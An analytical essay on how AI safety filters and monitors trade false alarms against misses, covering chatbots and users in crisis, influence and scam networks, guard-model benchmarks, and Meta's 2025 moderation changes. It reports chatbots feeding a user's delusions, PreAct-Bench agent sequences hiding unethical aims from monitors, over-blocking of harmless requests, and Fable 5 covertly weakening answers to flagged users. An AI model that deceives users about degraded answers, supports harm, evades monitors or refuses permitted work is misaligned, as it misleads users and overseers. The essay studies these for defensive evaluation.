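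In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a set of long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail on them. How good that is depends on whether the figure applies to whole conversations or to single replies. A 95% chance of handling a whole conversation safely would be a good result on such hard cases, but a 95% chance per reply would leave only a 36% chance of giving 20 safe replies in a row.

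A chatbot can contribute to a user's delusions even when no single request reveals the harm. Fortune (2025) describes a user named Brooks, with no history of mental illness, who spent about three weeks in a paranoid spiral while talking to ChatGPT. He came out of it with help from Google's Gemini, a rival chatbot. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI had changed ChatGPT to appeal to more people, which made it riskier for some of them. An early sign was a wave of emails to the company's leaders from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as nobody ever had. A filter applied only to those users' messages might have detected only enthusiasm.

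To catch risks that emerge slowly, a system has to keep track of earlier signs, just as a fraud filter has to connect requests from the same person. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them for a limited time and only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. A request that looks harmless on its own may then get a more careful answer because of what the user wrote last week.

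OpenAI reports that an update improved intended responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. When the relevant signs were spread across several conversations, the improvement was 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, but the rate for long conversations can't have been above two-thirds, whether the 50% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. The model therefore gave the wrong kind of reply in at least a third of these deliberately hard cases before the update.

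An error in a summary can also affect later conversations. Evaluators rated the summaries 4.93 out of 5 on average for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a summary wrongly records a novelist's research as a personal crisis, the novelist could later get guarded answers. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, but it tested this on everyday chats, which contain few harmless requests that resemble a crisis.

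GPT-6 Astra went through a similar test. Its system card describes conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger, but the whole conversation can. The model has to notice the implicit signs and calm the situation. OpenAI tested the model alone and with "safety context", a safeguard that combines signals from separate conversations. It reports significant gains on every set. Comparing the two versions can separate the effect of better judgment in the model from the effect of better evidence. Because the conversations imitate high-risk situations, the scores don't measure how often the same safeguards would misjudge ordinary users.

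### Lawsuits as allegations of misses

Families of people who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots have sued several AI companies, alleging that the chatbots led to or supported the deaths. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* mentions a widely reported suit by the family of a teenage boy and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into how chatbot makers measure harm to children and teenagers. By February 2026, a court had combined a number of the cases against OpenAI in one California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more.

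OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks the public to reserve judgment, arguing that the court cases are complex and initial filings often leave out many of the circumstances. The company promises to establish the facts first and to keep improving ChatGPT whatever the courts decide.

In filter terms, the families allege misses. Some also allege that a chatbot encouraged suicide, which is worse than a miss because it adds to the danger. Lawsuits can't be used to calculate a chatbot's recall, as interval cancers were in the Swedish mammography trial. Most families never sue, as Rottenberg's parents chose not to, and many may not know that the conversations exist. Lawsuits also leave out cases where a chatbot's reply led a user to seek help.

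The court records may still show whether a company's systems flagged a user, which outside tests cannot determine. If the systems did flag the user and nobody acted in time, the remedy is more reviewers or a faster response, but more reviewers would have made no difference if the systems never flagged the user at all.

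## Fraud, harassment and political manipulation

People in crisis often describe their state, or at least hint at it. But a fraudster or propagandist can leave out the one fact that makes a request harmful, and the request will still make sense. The wording may then give a filter no evidence of harm, so the evidence has to come from the account's other activity or from outside the service.

### Matched requests

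A debt collector and a scammer can ask a model for the same firm letter giving a customer seven days to pay an overdue bill, even though the scammer's debt doesn't exist. Harmful requests can also look like legitimate requests for political messages or satire.

| Legitimate request | Harmful twin | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| A letter demanding payment of a bill | The same letter about an invented debt | Whether the debt exists |
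| Comments for a campaign against higher power prices | The same comments for a foreign government posing as local residents | Who is behind them |
| A satirical poem about a town official | The same poem, sent to her home every night | Who receives it, and how often |

The second row follows from how the industry defines the harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who hide their identity or intentions, a definition that does not depend on the content of the message.

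As with the attackers and defenders who asked for the same exploit, identical wording makes d′ zero for a filter that scores only the text. For any threshold t

R = Pr(score > t | harmful) = Pr(score > t | harmless) = F

The ROC curve is a straight diagonal line, so precision equals prevalence at every threshold. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 payment letters are for scams. A threshold that flags a tenth of the letters catches 100 scams and blocks 9,900 honest letters. A threshold that flags half catches 500 scams and blocks 49,500 honest letters. Precision is 1% either way, the same as for letters picked at random.

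Most real requests don't match this closely. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes messages that promised guaranteed returns, told victims to keep conversations secret and urged them to act before an invented bonus expired. Some harassment is also obvious from its wording. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks when accounts that probably belonged to Chinese propagandists asked for insults aimed at the dissident Li Ying. A filter can catch requests like these. But someone who is refused can remove the insults or promises and ask again, so a careful adversary's requests will come to resemble the matched pairs.

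Even plainly fraudulent text can come from an innocent user, because people paste suspicious messages into chatbots to ask whether they are scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. At a ratio of three to one, about three in four of the conversations flagged by a filter that fired on every scam message would come from people trying to avoid being scammed.

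Fable 5's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud unless it involves malware or another cyber element. A deceptive email that delivers malware is therefore in the prohibited class, while an equally deceptive email asking for a bank transfer is out of scope. Anthropic uses separate classifiers to block some out-of-scope subjects, but it doesn't say whether fraud is one of them. A classifier can look for malware, but a false claim about a debt contains nothing comparable for it to recognize.

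### What 50 weak clues add up to

If a single request reveals a little, an operator can add up the scores of all the requests from one account. Let δ be the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, and σ the standard deviation within each group. Adding n scores multiplies the gap by n. If the scores within an account are independent, the standard deviation of their sum grows only by √n, so

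d′ for n requests = nδ / (σ√n) = √n × d′ for one request

A d′ of 0.3 is nearly useless for judging one request. Over 50 requests it rises to about 2.1, slightly below the diffuse filter's 2.5 in the earlier example.

Independence is a strong assumption. An honest debt collector writes stern letters all day, so her scores are high for the same harmless reason every time. If any two scores from one account have a correlation of ρ,

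d′ for n requests = d′ for one request × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

As n grows, this approaches d′/√ρ but never exceeds it. The table uses a threshold at which the filter wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts.

| Requests from the account | d′, independent | Recall | d′, correlation of 0.1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 2% | 0.30 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 8% | 0.69 | 5% |
| 50 | 2.1 | 42% | 0.87 | 7% |
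| 200 | 4.2 | 97% | 0.93 | 8% |

Even a modest correlation between requests removes most of the benefit of reading more of them. At a correlation of 0.1, any number of requests provides less evidence than ten independent ones. A different kind of evidence therefore helps much more than additional requests of the same kind, just as a biopsy after a mammogram adds more information than a second mammogram.

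Adding scores also doesn't help a filter detect perfectly matched requests, since √n times zero is zero. But such requests can still be suspicious in combination, which a filter can notice only by comparing them with one another. For example, a single request for a comment written as a worried mother or a student is ordinary, but an account that asks for the same opinion from a mother, a student, a clerk and an investor is probably trying to make that opinion look widely held.

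### How investigators found the accounts

OpenAI reported disrupting more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. The company says a meaningful share of the activity consists of "gray zone" requests, such as translating text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Its investigators therefore look for patterns of behavior instead of isolated exchanges.

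OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that offered to recover money for fraud victims, then charged them fees in advance. The scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their targets, sometimes asking for a reply in American English or in the style of a lawyer. A real lawyer with foreign clients might make the same requests, but these accounts also produced material for at least six law firms that seem not to have existed, reused the same "attorneys" at several of them, and made fake bar association membership cards.

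The strongest evidence can also appear in requests that don't involve deceiving anyone. Another network ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. Its members had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in a final payment. In a few cases, users asking for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". A single such request was enough to reveal the harm, but a filter trained on scam messages would not have been designed to examine tax questions.

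Political operations are harder to recognize because they often involve issues that people really debate. In the campaign that OpenAI reported in June 2026, accounts generated comments that any resident might have written, blaming data centers for higher household electricity bills. Other accounts posted the comments beside links to genuine news stories. But the users wrote their prompts in Chinese, asked for comments in English from invented Americans, and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. They also had ChatGPT edit work reports about how to keep fake social media accounts from being detected.

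Sometimes the evidence of a request's harm is on another company's platform. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven short posts with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under six different account names. One was viewed more than 150,000 times and another 57 times, a gap OpenAI attributes mainly to how many followers each account had. The harm from missing such a request can therefore vary more than a thousandfold for reasons that don't appear in the request.

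Signs that look separate can have one harmless cause. In a case of suspected recruitment of American officials, the users wrote in Chinese, worked during mainland Chinese business hours and used VPNs. An ordinary user in mainland China would show all three signs, including the VPN, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from there. So the three together are barely stronger evidence than any one of them. The better evidence was that the users posed as employees of a consulting company and sent flattering offers of vague, well-paid work. Even so, OpenAI notes that some requests resembled plausible recruitment emails, and concludes only that hostile recruitment was a possible aim.

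Tips from other companies make detection more accurate by narrowing the search to accounts that are more likely to be abusive. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a tip from WhatsApp, and a Russian operation aimed at Africa after one from Meta. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a scam network, and a detector has the 42% recall and 1% false-positive rate from the table. Only about 0.4% of the accounts it flags would belong to scam networks. If a tip narrowed the search to a group in which one account in five belonged to a scam network, that share would rise to 91%.

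Threat reports describe successes, so they can't show what share of networks a company finds. They also include little about honest users banned by mistake. Some of the labels they use are disputed. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the institute rejects the claim that it isn't a legitimate think tank.

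The person using a chatbot may not share the purpose of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers a Russian campaign in Latin America that hid behind a supposed research center. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the center's local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for and did their research in good faith. Much of what the center published was their own work, not AI text. If one of them had asked a chatbot for help, even a complete record of her account would have shown an honest researcher. OpenAI also points out that some users in the Cambodian network may have been victims of trafficking. Banning their accounts may still be right, but a ban does not establish that they are guilty.

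### Splitting the work

An adversary can make each account harder to detect by spreading requests over several accounts. Suppose a scammer splits 50 requests evenly among ten accounts. If the scores are independent, d′ per account falls from 2.1 to 0.67, and recall at the same threshold falls from 42% to about 5%. The detector still has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one account, but if investigators cannot connect that account to the others, they stop only a tenth of the work. Linking accounts, for example through a shared email address or a text that several of them edit, therefore helps more than a small improvement in scoring them.

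Some operators already divide their work across accounts, whether or not they do it to avoid detection. In a group of Korean-language accounts that OpenAI banned for developing malware, each account seemed to be used for one task, such as configuring a server or converting a browser extension. Many were active in the same narrow time windows, a pattern that can be seen only by comparing accounts.

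Operators also use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that came back after a ban and also used other companies' tools to make videos. No single company sees all of such an operation's requests, so each has less evidence than in the calculation for one account. Companies can recover some of that evidence by sharing findings. OpenAI used a report by Anthropic to link an operation that Anthropic had disrupted to one that OpenAI had banned the year before.

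Refusing a request may not stop the campaign behind it. In October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same operation, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. However, the posts that OpenAI could find attracted almost no attention, and because the user returned, investigators got a detailed account of the wider program.

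### Guard models tested by subject

Guard models are classifiers that developers can place in front of another model. If the difference between narrow and diffuse harms matters in practice, they should do better on technical subjects than on social and political ones. Early tests of unnecessary refusals mostly compared models with one another. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 machine-written prompts in ten categories.

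A fair comparison of categories needs both recall and the false-positive rate for each one. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports both for individual risk categories, including separate categories within law. Many other tests report only F1, a single score that combines precision and recall.

*PreAct-Bench* gives F1 scores by subject, and its design resembles the matched pairs above. It contains 1,000 sequences of actions by an AI agent, in pairs that share a task. One sequence in each pair has a hidden unethical aim, but each of its early steps looks innocent on its own. In an example about university admissions, an agent publishes criteria, adjusts the scoring and discusses how applicants fit with faculty, to favor candidates chosen in advance. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one.

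Half of the sequences are unethical, so precision is R/(R + F) and the F1 score becomes

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + F)

A monitor that flags everything has R = F = 1 and an F1 of 0.667. If a monitor does at least as well as guessing, F lies between 0 and R, so a low F1 confines recall to a narrow range. The table gives this range for Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard-8B, alongside the scores of a general model and human annotators.

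| Subject | Qwen3Guard-8B, F1 | Recall implied | GPT-5.4, F1 | People, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 0.357 | 22–28% | 0.855 | 0.904 |
| Academia | 0.312 | 18–23% | 0.876 | 0.926 |
| Politics | 0.204 | 11–13% | 0.777 | 0.865 |
| Law and contracts | 0.199 | 11–12% | 0.788 | 0.926 |
| Daily life | 0.039 | 2% | 0.779 | 0.916 |

The guard model did best on cybersecurity and missed almost everything in the daily life category, which fits the idea that technical harms leave clearer traces. The other results fit this idea less well. GPT-5.4 did slightly better on academia than on cybersecurity, and the open model gpt-oss-120b scored higher on politics (0.517) than on cybersecurity (0.489). People found politics hardest, by a small margin.

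Qwen3Guard's developers built it to classify prompts and responses, and *PreAct-Bench* removes the openly harmful steps that it would normally look for. Qwen3Guard's low scores therefore do not mean that it misses most harmful requests in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 scored much higher, so the remaining steps still contain evidence a monitor can use when it considers them together. The researchers found that most errors by another family of models came from judging steps one at a time or trusting official-looking procedures.

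Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, looked for the evidence inside the model. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. At each layer the researchers measured how far the model's internal state pointed in a direction that separates harmful prompts from safe ones. These are their averages for a 32-layer version of Meta's Llama:

| Category | Layer at which the harm signal appears | Share of layers at which it rises |
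|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 9.1 | 81% |
| Hate speech | 10.8 | 75% |
| Cyberattack | 11.3 | 77% |
| Social stereotypes | 19.4 | 58% |
| Harmless prompts | – | 49% |

Hate speech produced about as clear a signal as cyberattacks, although people often treat it as a matter of opinion. Stereotypes produced a signal only a little steadier than that of harmless prompts. A company that reports one figure for "hate" may therefore be averaging easily detected slurs with insinuations that are harder to detect. The signal averages have no measure of spread, so they can't be converted into d′, and a weak signal inside one model doesn't prove that every filter would perform poorly.

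The same study compared unnamed guard models on eight public test sets. The guard with the best average had an F1 score of 96.4 out of 100 on a set of jailbreaks but 78.9 on ToxicChat, a collection of messages that people had sent to a chatbot. The researchers' own detector was similarly weak on ToxicChat, which they attribute to harms that are implicit or depend on context. But F1 also falls when harmful cases are rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, so the gap between the two scores exaggerates the difference in difficulty.

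The false alarm rate depended heavily on which harmless prompts were tested. One version of the researchers' detector wrongly flagged an average of 1.4% of prompts across seven sets of harmless prompts. It flagged none of the programming tasks or school mathematics problems, but 6.1% of a set of everyday instructions, which are closer to what most people ask a chatbot. As with the detectors of hijacked agents, the average is hard to interpret without a description of the harmless cases.

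### When labelers disagree

The moderate agreement between labelers in *PreAct-Bench* varied by subject. At least two people judged each of 40 sequences per subject as ethical or not. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.464, but it was 0.536 for politics and 0.359 for cybersecurity, even though the cybersecurity annotators had a background in the field. If cybersecurity harms are narrow and political harms are diffuse, we would expect more agreement on cybersecurity. With only 40 sequences per subject, chance alone could easily produce this gap, so the result doesn't support the expected pattern but isn't good evidence against it either.

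A simple model shows how far such disagreement limits the accuracy that anyone can measure. Suppose every sequence has a true answer, half are unethical, and each labeler independently gets a share ε of them wrong. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − ε)² + ε². Chance agreement is one half, so the corrected agreement, α, is twice this probability minus 1, or

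α = (1 − 2ε)²

An agreement of 0.464 then implies an error rate of about 16%. A perfect filter would score only 84% against one such person's labels, and a filter that scored higher would have learned some of that person's mistakes. Using the majority verdict of three people would raise the perfect filter's score to about 93%, provided that they don't all make the same mistakes. People who share a political outlook may well make the same mistakes when they judge political material.

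The human results in *PreAct-Bench* do not fit this simple model. An F1 of 0.904 for cybersecurity suggests that about 90% of judgments matched the intended answer. Independent errors at that rate would give an agreement of 0.64, but the reported agreement is 0.359. The researchers excluded annotators whose F1 was below 0.3, which raises the human scores. If the agreement figures include those annotators, the exclusion would explain part of the mismatch.

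High agreement among labelers can also be misleading. They might all call the debt collector's letter harmless, and they would all be wrong about the scammer's copy. A filter that allowed both would get a perfect score against their labels. *PreAct-Bench* avoids this problem because its creators wrote the hidden aims and so know the answer. The drawback is that a language model, rather than a real wrongdoer, wrote the sequences.

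### How common harmful requests are

*PreAct-Bench* assumes that 8% of requests in real use are malicious, citing ToxicChat and WildChat, a public collection of conversations. It illustrates the base-rate problem with a detector that catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 10% of the others. At a prevalence of 8%, the detector's precision, the share of flagged requests that are malicious, is 44%. The paper calls a monitor informative if, at the same prevalence, the monitor misses at most 25% of the unethical sequences and has a precision of at least 70%. No model met both conditions.

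The choice of 8% strongly affects the results. Google's open model Gemma3-27B missed 14% of the unethical sequences and had a precision of 35%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 14%. GPT-5.4 missed 31% but raised no false alarms (100% precision). If it judged all 500 ethical sequences, its underlying false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three.

| Precision when malicious requests are | 8% | 1% | 0.1% |
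|---|---|---|---|
| Detector in the researchers' illustration | 44% | 8% | 0.9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 35% | 6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4, lowest precision still possible | 91% | 54% | 10% |

A monitor with a perfect score at 8% could thus be wrong nine times out of ten at 0.1%. The researchers acknowledge that the share of malicious user requests is only the closest available substitute for the share of misbehavior by AI agents, which their test concerns.

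The 8% figure may also not apply to commercial services. ToxicChat's messages came from a public demonstration of an open model, and WildChat's came from people who let their conversations be published in return for free access to ChatGPT. These users may be more inclined to test a chatbot's limits than people who pay to use one at work. But people planning a serious crime have good reason to avoid a service that publishes what they write.

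The 8% figure also depends on what counts as malicious. Labels for toxic content include insults and sexual material, which are much more common than requests for weapons. They leave out polite scam letters, such as a demand to pay an invented debt, because no one can tell from the letter that the debt isn't real. The figure may therefore be far too high for a filter that looks for one grave harm, even though it omits much of the fraud.

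Labeling errors inflate estimates of how common harmful requests are and distort estimates of a filter's recall, the share of harmful requests it catches. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and labelers recognize every harmful request but also mislabel 1% of the harmless ones. They would mark about 11 requests in 1,000 as harmful. A perfect filter would flag only the one that is actually harmful, so its measured recall would be about 9%.

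The prevalence of fraud depends on how a service counts it. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a fraud network, and each of these accounts sends 20 times as many requests as an ordinary one, fraudsters send about 2% of all requests. But much of what they send is translation and office work, and a reviewer reading one request at a time would mark most of it as harmless. The same service could then report a prevalence of 0.1% if it counts accounts, 2% if it counts every request from those accounts, and almost zero if it counts only requests whose wording looks harmful.

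## What operators gain and lose by moving the threshold

Companies seldom publish what happens after they move a threshold. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a partial exception. In January 2025 it loosened its filters for diffuse harms such as bullying and hate speech, and it has since reported on mistaken removals and on the harmful content that remains. Its filters screen posts instead of requests to an AI model, but they involve the same trade-off between blocking harmless content and missing harmful content.

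### Meta's change of January 2025

Meta kept automated detection for illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. For less severe ones, it would rely more on user reports before taking action. Zuckerberg (2025), in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, presented the change as a return to free expression after growing pressure from governments and established media to censor more. In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of items a day. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, excluding actions against large spam attacks.

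Meta turned off the automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before removing content. These steps reduce false alarms but increase misses. Meta also gave some classifiers additional signals, which can reduce false alarms without adding misses.

Waiting for reports makes more sense for bullying than for terrorism. Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) explains that a crude greeting may be harmless between close friends and hurtful from anyone else. The recipient knows which it is, so a report adds evidence that the text doesn't contain. But the report comes after the target has read the message, and a slur may go unreported in a group whose members all enjoy it. For teenagers, Meta hides bullying without waiting for a report, which fits the cost rule if bullying harms them more.

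### Fewer mistakes and more violent content

Meta reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. Both figures describe the number of mistakes, which a company can halve by removing half as much content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first worldwide figures for precision, which were more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 they were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%, so precision may have improved by anywhere from about 1 to 12 percentage points.

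Meta tracks misses by estimating prevalence, the share of what people view that breaks its rules. Prevalence counts only the harm that got past the filters, while a base rate also includes the harm they caught. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributes to a spike in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose much more.

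| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of views on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

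The figure also rose in the second quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to its changes to reduce mistakes. It tripled over 18 months, but this is easy to miss because each report highlights the change from the previous period.

We can estimate how far recall might have fallen. If p is the share of views that would go to violating content without a filter, the share that remains is roughly

v = p(1 − R)

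A rise in v from 0.065% to 0.09% with no change in p means that misses grew by 38%. If the filters had been catching 80% of the violent content, they would now catch about 72%. If people were also sharing more of it, the catch rate fell by less. Meta publishes neither p nor R, so we can't tell whether the rise in v came from a change in p, R, or both.

### What the removals Meta gave up were worth

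Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* covers a June 2026 study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that wants stricter moderation. Using Meta's own reports, the group found that automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million in the six months before Meta reduced moderation to 17.2 million in the six months after. User reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million.

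Meta estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals were mistakes. At 20%, at most 7 million of the original 35 million removals were wrong, so at least 10.8 million of the 17.8 million missing removals would have been correct under the old rules. At 10%, at most 3.5 million were wrong and at least 14.3 million of the missing removals would have been correct. The change was therefore worthwhile only if wrongly removing a post is at least 1.5 to 4 times as bad as leaving up a post that breaks the rules. Someone who cares a great deal about free speech may accept that ratio for insults, but few people would accept it for threats. These figures hold only if people posted about as much prohibited material as before and Meta's error rate applied to these categories. If the hate speech filters were much less accurate than average, the trade-off was better.

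Supporters of the change think the old filters silenced too much legitimate speech. Inserra (2025), in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, praised the new rules and the effort to reduce mistakes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging makes mistakes and pointed to reports that the company had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. It worried that Meta might apply the looser rules only to popular American political subjects.

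### Threats against members of Congress

CCDH also used language models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the House of Representatives. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* (2026) reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 in the six months before the change to 78,000 in the six months after. But Meta had also begun recommending more political content, and the sample grew from 2.2 million to 5.6 million comments.

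| | Six months before | Six months after | Growth in number | Growth per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Hateful comments | 6,900 | more than 30,000 | 4.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | none |

The number of threats matters most to the politicians, but the rate per comment is a better measure for judging the filters. That rate rose for threats and hate but not for bullying. The rise may have other causes, because a new president took office in the same month and the study had no comparison group. Ynetnews gives the accuracy of the classification as about 79%. This can't be the accuracy on all comments, because errors on 21% of them would far outnumber the roughly 1% labeled abusive. If it means that 79% of the comments labeled abusive really were, the counts are about a quarter too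 high in both periods and the growth rates still hold.

Meta questioned the study's conclusions and said the prevalence of hate speech in its own data was stable throughout 2025. Both findings could be correct, because an average over everything people view on Facebook could hide a large increase on the pages of 100 politicians.

Meta's definition of hate speech had also changed. Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* describes rules from early 2025 that allow more derogatory language, particularly about immigrants and transgender people. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights organization, argues that Meta's figures therefore probably don't reflect what happens on its platforms. A violating post that Meta missed in 2024 may not count as a violation in 2025, which lowers measured prevalence even though the post stays up. The rule change also lowers the number of recorded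 mistakes.

Better labeling can move the figure in the other direction. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes an earlier rise in violent content to better training for the people who label its samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says AI will help with the measurement starting with the next report. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the bullying figure counts only cases that a reviewer can recognize without a deeper understanding of the context. It therefore covers the part of the problem that most resembles a narrow harm and leaves out the diffuse part.

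Someone outside the company could settle much of this by using the same rules to label samples from before and after the change. In UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms*, a coalition of campaign groups asks Meta to hire an independent party to assess the effects.

### Who pays for each error in an AI service

On Facebook, the target of a threat can see it and report it. When an AI model helps write the threat, only the user who asked for it sees the exchange. The operator may learn of the miss only if a victim, journalist or court traces the harm back to the model, and for most scam letters nobody will. Users notice a false refusal at once, and they may be paying customers who can complain or cancel.

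An operator that responds to its own losses will therefore set a different threshold from one that counts everybody's. Let a be the share of the cost of a false alarm that the operator feels, and b the share of the cost of a miss. The operator gains by blocking when

q / (1 − q) > (a / b) × (C_FP / C_FN)

For society as a whole, the right-hand side is C_FP/C_FN. The operator blocks too little if a > b and too much if a < b. b can exceed 1 because a scandal may hurt a company more than the underlying harm hurt anyone.

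In these invented examples, a false block costs the user $1 and the operator 10 cents in lost business.

| Type of miss | Expected damage to society | Expected loss to the operator | Society would block above odds of | Operator would block above odds of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scam letter | $500 | $0.50 | 1 to 500 | 1 to 5 |
| A minor slip in a feared category | $100 | $10,000 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 100,000 |
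| Help with a catastrophic attack | $1 million | $10,000 | 1 to 1 million | 1 to 100,000 |

Liability raises b only where someone can prove a connection, which is much easier for one spectacular attack than for 10,000 small frauds. Publicity works similarly. The 19-day suspension of Fable 5 under export controls followed a bypass that Anthropic considered minor. Competition raises a, because refused users can switch to a competitor. Severity raises C_FN for everyone, but the operator's loss stops growing once the company has lost everything.

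This suggests the hypothesis that companies block too much in the narrow categories that the public fears and too little in diffuse ones, where misses are hard to trace. The broad blocking of biology at Fable 5's launch fits this pattern. So does Meta's decision to keep automated detection for terrorism while relaxing it for insults.

### Evidence against the hypothesis

Operators would still be stricter about weapons if they correctly weighed the harm from every mistake, because missing a weapons request is much worse than missing an insult, and filters for diffuse harms make more mistakes at any given recall. Their strictness therefore doesn't prove that their incentives are distorted. Showing a distortion would require an estimate of the harm to society that doesn't depend on operators' choices.

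Meta's history before 2025 is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Meta estimated that it was making a very large number of mistaken removals, and it responded by loosening enforcement against mostly diffuse harms. If Zuckerberg is right about the cause, pressure from governments and the press had given the company strong reason to avoid misses in those categories. Later the political pressure changed direction, and Meta moved the threshold accordingly. Lawsuits over suicide have also made misses costly in a category that is partly diffuse. What companies fear therefore depends on who is scrutinizing them, and that scrutiny only sometimes focuses on narrow harms.

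Too much blocking also tends not to last. Anthropic reduced false alarms from its biology and security filters within three months of Fable 5's launch. When users can see the errors, complaints and competition seem to push operators to correct them. The correction was partial because Anthropic deliberately kept a wide safety margin.

Companies also spend heavily on some harms that they could probably get away with ignoring. In 2025, Meta removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centers and more than 159 million scam advertisements. It removed 92% of those advertisements before anyone reported them. That percentage covers only the advertisements Meta removed, so it doesn't measure recall, the share of all scam advertisements that Meta caught. These figures show that Meta makes a real effort, but not whether it does enough.

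For the worst harms, the hypothesis may even be backward. In the earlier example, a miss that raises the chance of a $1 trillion attack by one in a million does $1 million of expected damage. A company worth $10 billion can lose only $10,000 in expectation, so it would block less than it should, as in the last row of the table. A company worth $965 billion has nearly the full $1 million at stake and could err toward blocking too much. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives that valuation for Anthropic in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

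A narrower version of the hypothesis survives these objections. Operators probably give too much weight to misses that outsiders can trace and publicize, and too little to the rest. Many diffuse harms are hard for outsiders to trace and publicize, but a lawsuit or a newspaper investigation can expose one of them.

### Answers weakened without notice

Users usually notice a filter's false alarms while nobody notices its misses, but this imbalance disappears if the operator hides what the filter does. Anthropic tried this when it launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its 319-page system card disclosed a filter for requests about building advanced AI models, such as designing the systems that train them or the chips they run on. Fable 5 would still answer flagged users, but it would deliberately give them a weaker answer without telling them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi,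 preserves the original wording, which lists altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal state among the methods. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

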